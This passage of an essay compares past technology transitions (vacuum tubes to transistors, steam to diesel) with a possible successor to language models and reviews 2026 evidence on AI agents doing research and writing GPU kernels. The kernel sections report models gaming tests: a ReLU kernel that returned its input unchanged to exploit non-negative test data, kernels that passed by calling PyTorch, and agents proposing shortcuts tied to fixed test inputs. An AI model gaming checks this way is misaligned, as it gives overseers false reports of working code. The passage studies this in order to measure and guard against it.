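The tube makers knew about the new technology. AT&T, whose Bell Laboratories invented the transistor in 1947, licensed it widely and invited other companies to visit. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999), in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996*, note that the tube makers also had large research laboratories and sold whole electronic systems. They conclude that the transistor destroyed competence in the firms' tube operations but enhanced the competence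 of each firm as a whole.

That didn't make them the leaders. The figures for 1959 compare Western Electric (AT&T's manufacturing arm) and eight tube makers with newer firms.

| | Western Electric and tube makers | Newer firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government research money | $12.7 million (78%) | $3.5 million (22%) |
| Companies' own research money | $27.2 million (50%) | $26.8 million (50%) |
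| Semiconductor sales | $149.5 million (37%) | $252.1 million (63%) |

For every dollar of research money, the newer firms sold $8.32 of semiconductors and the older ones $3.75. This ratio is a crude measure of skill, since research leads to sales only later and some of it had other purposes. The older group includes the company that invented the transistor, so the tube makers' share of sales was below 37%.

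Vacuum-tube makers did best in transistors where the requirements were lowest. TIME's *Transistor Transition* reports that RCA, General Electric and Sylvania dominated transistors for consumer products, while newer firms such as Texas Instruments led in many of the high-quality ones. Seven tube makers also defended the old product by forming a council to resist semiconductors. Television Digest (1960) mentions the council's book comparing tubes with transistors, and also carries news of semiconductor devices from RCA, Sylvania and Philco.

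Know-how went out of date within the transistor business too. The first transistors mostly used germanium, which was easier to work with than silicon. In 1957 the average silicon transistor sold in the United States cost $17.81, nearly ten times as much as a germanium one. By 1965 it cost $0.86, less than twice as much. Much of the fall in price came from the planar process, which Fairchild, a new company, developed to make many silicon transistors at once. The process didn't work with germanium, and it made obsolete most of the production lines that the military had helped pay for. For a forecaster this may be the more worrying example, because the product and the customers stayed the same.

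### Steam-locomotive builders after diesel

Three companies built America's steam locomotives. The American Locomotive Company (ALCo) and Baldwin each had about 40% of the market, and Lima had the rest. *Corporate Culture And Marketing In The American Railway Locomotive Industry* (Churella, 1995) explains how all three lost the market to companies that had never built a steam locomotive.

ALCo had an early lead in diesel locomotives. It helped to build an experimental one in 1924, bought a maker of diesel engines in 1929, and sold 83% of the country's diesel locomotives in 1935. That year Electro-Motive, a subsidiary of General Motors, opened its own factory, and in 1936 ALCo's share fell to 23%. Electro-Motive's market share rose from 17% in 1935 to 89% in 1957. ALCo built its last steam locomotive in 1948 and left the locomotive business in 1969. Baldwin and Lima merged in 1950 and stopped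 making locomotives a few years later.

According to Churella, ALCo's diesel technology was about as good as that of its rival, Electro-Motive, until the 1960s, but its way of doing business did not carry over from steam. Skilled craftsmen had built steam locomotives to each railway's design, and the railways already knew how to run them. ALCo therefore had little practice in standardised production, training or sales. Electro-Motive's founder, Harold Hamilton, had learned these things at a truck company, where he taught men who drove horses to drive trucks. His company sold standard designs with guarantees, spare parts and instructors. In 1939 a railway could buy a small diesel for $750 a month and save about $1,500 a month by using it.

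ALCo's share collapsed several years before the government limited diesel production during the Second World War and the older builders had to go on supplying steam, so these wartime restrictions don't explain the collapse. Huddleston (1986) also points out that Fairbanks-Morse failed too, although it entered the market in 1944 and didn't have to build steam locomotives.

Know-how from steam locomotives was of limited use for diesels, but a great deal carried over from other industries. ALCo's engines came from a company that had built them for ships and power plants, and its generators and motors came mainly from General Electric. ALCo never learned to make the electrical parts itself. In 1960 General Electric introduced its own large diesel locomotive, and by 1968 General Electric had 33.2% of the market and ALCo had 2.6%. A successor to language models might likewise draw on robotics or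 simulation as much as on language models, and a forecast that counts only know-how from today's leading approach would leave out those other sources.

### Which features predict carry-over

The table compares the cases with the four degrees of change in AI. The matches are loose, because a factory has no training objective.

| Change | Closest degree of change | What carried over | What happened to the firms |
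| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generations of aligners | New component | Components, but not knowledge of how they interact | A different leader every time |
| Lithium to sodium | New component | Most process steps, sites and skill | The same companies lead so far |
| Tape to battery | New objective | Coating and winding | Sony was first to market, later sold the business |
| Steam to diesel | New computing basis for the engine, little change to the rest | Frames and bodies | ALCo left in 1969 |
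| Tubes to transistors | New computing basis | Research laboratories, customers and knowledge of circuits | 37% of sales in 1959, including Western Electric |

Shared process steps seem to best predict whether know-how carries over. Sony's tape lines were useful for batteries because both products need an even coat on a moving sheet, although they are otherwise very different. Tubes and transistors do the same job in a circuit, but making them involves almost none of the same steps. Shared equipment is a weaker predictor, because it usually follows from shared steps and can lose its value when one step changes, as the military's transistor lines did. Shared suppliers seem to matter least. ALCo could buy good electrical equipment from General Electric, but so could anyone else, and General Electric eventually became a competitor. Sodium-ion battery makers can use lithium-ion know-how even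 though their materials suppliers are still much less developed.

By this standard, a successor that multiplies large matrices and learns by gradient descent would resemble the sodium-ion battery, whatever its purpose, and one that did neither would be closer to the transistor. But looking only at the list of steps can be misleading. Almost every component of the aligners carried over, and Kasper still built a machine that its customers rarely used in the new way.

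The fate of the firms matters to the argument about AI only because the argument assumes that the owners of the old resources will quickly put them to use. If a leading laboratory misjudges a new architecture, as Kasper misjudged Canon's machine, the know-how has to reach someone else. Knowledge of transistors spread fast because AT&T shared what it knew and engineers kept leaving to start new companies. William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left AT&T's Bell Laboratories in 1955 to found a company, and in 1957 eight of his staff left to start Fairchild's semiconductor business. AI engineers also change jobs often, but their employers are more secretive than AT&T was. A new company could rent computing power but would have to hire people who know how to use it.

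These cases are not a proper test, because their outcomes were known before anyone chose them. Someone could cite batteries to argue that know-how carries over or vacuum tubes to argue that it doesn't, and some cases can be used to argue either side. The transistor destroyed the value of a tube factory, yet tube makers dominated part of the transistor market. ALCo lost everything, yet the railways replaced almost all their steam locomotives within about 15 years of the war, with technology that came largely from other industries. Research on companies has a similar problem. *Architectural Innovation* explains why leaders fail, while *Organisational Responses to Discontinuous Innovation* (2004) examines how some of them survive, so someone who read only one would get a different idea of what usually happens depending on which they chose.

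## Whether AI agents can rebuild lost know-how

Locomotive builders and tube makers had to hire or retrain people when old skills became obsolete. Developers of a new AI architecture could give much of the work of rebuilding know-how to language models. Even if these models never reach general intelligence, they may be good enough at engineering to rewrite the software and find new settings. Carry-over would then matter less. For example, if engineers needed two months to write a fast attention kernel and agents can write its replacement in two days, discarding the old one causes little delay.

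This would save premise 4, that existing resources will suit a successor with little rework, because a lot of easy rework can take no more effort than a little difficult rework. It would change Byrnes's forecast less, since he expects a successor to need little research anyway.

### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often the company's agents finish the work that its researchers give them. Without help, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

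OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains how the company first made such estimates. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI changed the method somewhat for November, and that some failures may come from ambiguous or impossible requests. On the other hand, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have learned to delegate the tasks that agents do well, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

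The success rate varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs and serves models. The Russian report also gives 29% for building the environments used to train and test models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 43% for research infrastructure in general.

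The 25% is the most relevant figure for a new architecture because serving code depends on how the network stores and reuses earlier text, whereas an error curve looks much the same whatever network produced it. MiniMax had to redesign its serving code for linear attention, and vLLM's developers had to write new kernels for M3. The 29% may matter as much for a successor that learns by acting, because its developers would need many environments for it to practise in.

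An agent with a 25% success rate could do more than a quarter of the work, because it can retry the tasks it fails. If every attempt had an independent 25% chance and a test could recognise success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed 1 − 0.75^8 = 90% of the time. In practice an agent probably fails at the same hard tasks repeatedly, so the real figure would be lower. People can also step in, as they did at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data. OpenAI also says its GPT-5.6 Sol model helped improve the company's serving software and cut serving costs by 20%, though that was an existing system.

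### Choosing experiments

Working with a new architecture also requires deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from programming. The model being tested designs experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it on a single H100 chip. The eight tasks cover topics such as choosing training data, pretraining language models and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time.

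Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task under the same conditions, and used the best attempt as the baseline. A model that needs 20 chip hours to match a score the expert reached in 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was on average 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. An auditing agent searched every run for forbidden methods, such as training on the validation data. The researchers checked its findings by hand and discarded submissions that relied on cheating. The auditor found no cheating in Opus 5.5's final submissions.

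Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that nobody can train a model on them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any task involved an unfamiliar architecture, but the listed topics sound like ordinary work on language models.

None of the 540 submissions from 18 models contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, and 72% of them combined published components without changing them. This lack of originality is a bigger problem for discovering a successor architecture than for rebuilding the know-how around one, because many of the fixes that earlier architecture changes needed, such as MiniMax's smaller ε in AdamW, were adjustments to known methods.

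Two other results are less encouraging. When the researchers withheld the scoring method and the validation data on four of the tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but it is relevant here because developers of a new architecture may well lack a good measure of progress. Models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether an improvement was real. The best experts began by measuring how much identical runs differed, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Failing to repeat experiments would be more harmful with a new architecture, since nobody would know yet how much its results vary by chance.

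### Kernels and false speed-ups

Agents should be well suited to writing kernels, because programmers can write a slow, simple version of any new operation and compare the fast kernel's output with it, but the comparison has to be thorough. In KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, models try to write GPU kernels that run faster than PyTorch, and the standard test inputs contain no negative numbers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *KernelBench-Verified* that GPT-5.5 had exploited this on ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Its kernel returned the input unchanged and appeared to be 374 times as fast as PyTorch.

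The researchers added hidden tests with negative, larger and smaller inputs. They also switched on a faster arithmetic mode in PyTorch that users can enable with one line of code. GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, fell from 1.43 times PyTorch's speed to 0.88 times. In May 2026, these models had five attempts at each problem but couldn't test or revise their code, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can.

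False speed-ups have distorted other results too. *LARK* (2026) cites a 2025 study of kernels that appeared 50 to 120 times as fast because they exploited the test software. Without the affected tasks, the average speed-up fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) describes models that passed tests by using PyTorch for the calculation. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max was correct 84.8% of the time but used the required kernel language only 43.8%.

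Some faults are harder to find because tests have to allow for small rounding differences. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) reports faults in kernels that had passed both ordinary tests and proofs that treat numbers as exact. It recommends computer-checked proofs that account for rounding. Rounding differences can stop a model from learning, as the mismatch between two programs did with MiniMax-M1. An agent could have written both programs, and each could have passed its own test.

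### Chips that models have hardly seen

Most results so far come from tests on familiar technology. *From Experience to Expertise* (2026) attributes agents' success with Nvidia's GPUs partly to the large amount of public code and the mature tools. Tests on chips with little public code show how well agents do without that help.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cold-Start Drafting and Continual Refining*, gave GPT-5.2 four attempts at each kernel. On single operations, it succeeded 92% of the time in CUDA, Nvidia's language, but only 14% in Ascend C, the language for Huawei's AI chips. On chains of operations, it succeeded 90% of the time in CUDA and 2% in Ascend C. The researchers then allowed 30 attempts per kernel in Ascend C and compared ways of using them.

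| How GPT-5.2 used its attempts | Single operations correct | Chains correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent attempts | 19% | 3% |
| Repeated revision | 41% | 3% |
| OpenAI's coding agent Codex | 70% | 22% |
| Memory of earlier attempts | 90% | 76% |

The memory in the last row stores code, error messages and advice from all the kernels so far, while the model's weights stay fixed. Each item has a value *Q*, which estimates how useful it is. After an attempt that used the item, the system replaces *Q* with *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*), where *r* is 1 if the kernel worked and −1 if it failed, and α sets how fast the value changes. The system therefore retrieves useful items more often, and lessons from simple kernels help with complicated ones.

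Further revision made the kernels a median of 3.6 times as fast, measured only against the system's own first working versions. To exclude rigged solutions, the researchers automatically rejected kernels that called ready-made PyTorch functions, then had a model inspect the rest for subtler tricks.

Feedback made an even larger difference on Amazon's Trainium chips. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6% of 150 tasks in a single attempt and 77.3% when it could compile and test its code up to ten times. In one example, an agent called a function that didn't exist, learned the right name from the error message, corrected the shape of its data and produced a working kernel on the fourth try. Opus 4.8 also solved 74% of the hardest tasks, which cover whole parts of networks, including Transformer layers and Mamba blocks. The tests compared each kernel's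 output with PyTorch's on random inputs but didn't measure speed.

Agents can also write some of the missing documentation. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, describes a team's entry in a September 2026 competition to speed up three kernels on a chip from the Korean company FuriosaAI. The chip's programming language was new and had little documentation. Agents running Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra summarised the manual, measured the chip with small test programs and turned compiler errors into rules. When the organisers changed the software partway through, the agents rechecked these rules. Of the 141 rules in the final list, 78 still held, 16 needed rewriting, 2 were obsolete and the agents could not confirm or refute the other 45.

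After 12 days the kernels were 9.3 times as fast as the organisers' baseline, which put the team seventh of 79 on the public leaderboard. Speedups for individual kernels ranged from 3.75-fold to 19-fold, mainly because some baseline kernels were much slower than others. Chun also compared each kernel's running time with the time the chip needs just to move the weights, a measure that depends less on the baseline. Each kernel took at most 25% longer than that minimum.

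The agents also proposed shortcuts that relied on the fixed test inputs, such as assuming the current word was always at position 137. The team accepted these at first. The organisers then introduced more varied inputs, which would have broken six of the ten shortcuts. The team banned all of them, and Chun leaves the 44 affected scores out of the results.

Chun never ran the agents without the documentation they had written, so its contribution is unknown. Better evidence comes from JAXBench, which Chun cites and which tests kernels for Google's TPUs. Adding documentation that people had selected raised the share of correct kernels from 5.8% to 37.3%, with no other change to the method.

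In the competition, the chip was unfamiliar to the agents, but the kernels came from a familiar network, Gemma 4, one of Google's language models. On an Nvidia GPU, agents would know the programming language, but for a new architecture they might first have to find a better way to arrange the calculation, as researchers did for lightning attention. That is closer to mathematics than to programming, and it may not be a serious obstacle given how many mathematical problems OpenAI's agents have solved.

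### When feedback takes months

In the FuriosaAI competition, each job on the chip lasted at most 70 seconds, so agents could correct their mistakes quickly. A large training run can take weeks or months. If retuning a new architecture took a year, with six months spent writing and debugging code and six waiting for training runs, agents that did the coding ten times as fast would reduce the total to 6.6 months. Faster coding alone could not bring it below six months.

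Better experiments could shorten the wait as well. If they reduced the computation agents need for experiments by a factor of 2.3, as in TasteVal, the total would fall to about 3.2 months. But TasteVal's tasks fit on one chip, and scoring a result usually takes less than ten minutes. The reasoning weakness in MiniMax's hybrid became clear only at a larger scale, so an agent that ran only small experiments would probably have missed it too.

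Agents could also skip experiments whose results they can predict. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from each experiment's description and the results of earlier ones. They estimate that models have closed about half of the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that chance variation allows. Models would have fewer earlier results to learn from with a new architecture, so their predictions would probably be worse at first.

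Agents have done poorly when nobody could define success in advance. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a team based at Princeton gave agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars to spend and six days. The original papers' authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day because of poor or artificial data, and they stopped with over half of their budget for using AI models unspent. The test covered only two cases, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Still, a developer who made the same mistake of giving up on a good idea after a bad early test would reject a new architecture too soon.

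In its September report, OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as agents remove others. But when the company asked its researchers how much of their team's computing power they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30%. They evidently think agents can make up for a good deal of lost computing power.

METR has estimated how much agents speed up AI research as a whole at Anthropic. Naam reports that the company's own index of model capabilities has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, and that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that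 higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Anthropic was presumably improving a kind of model it already knew how to train. Agents might help a laboratory less with an unfamiliar architecture, because they would have less prior work to draw on, or they might help more, because routine engineering would make up a larger share of the work.
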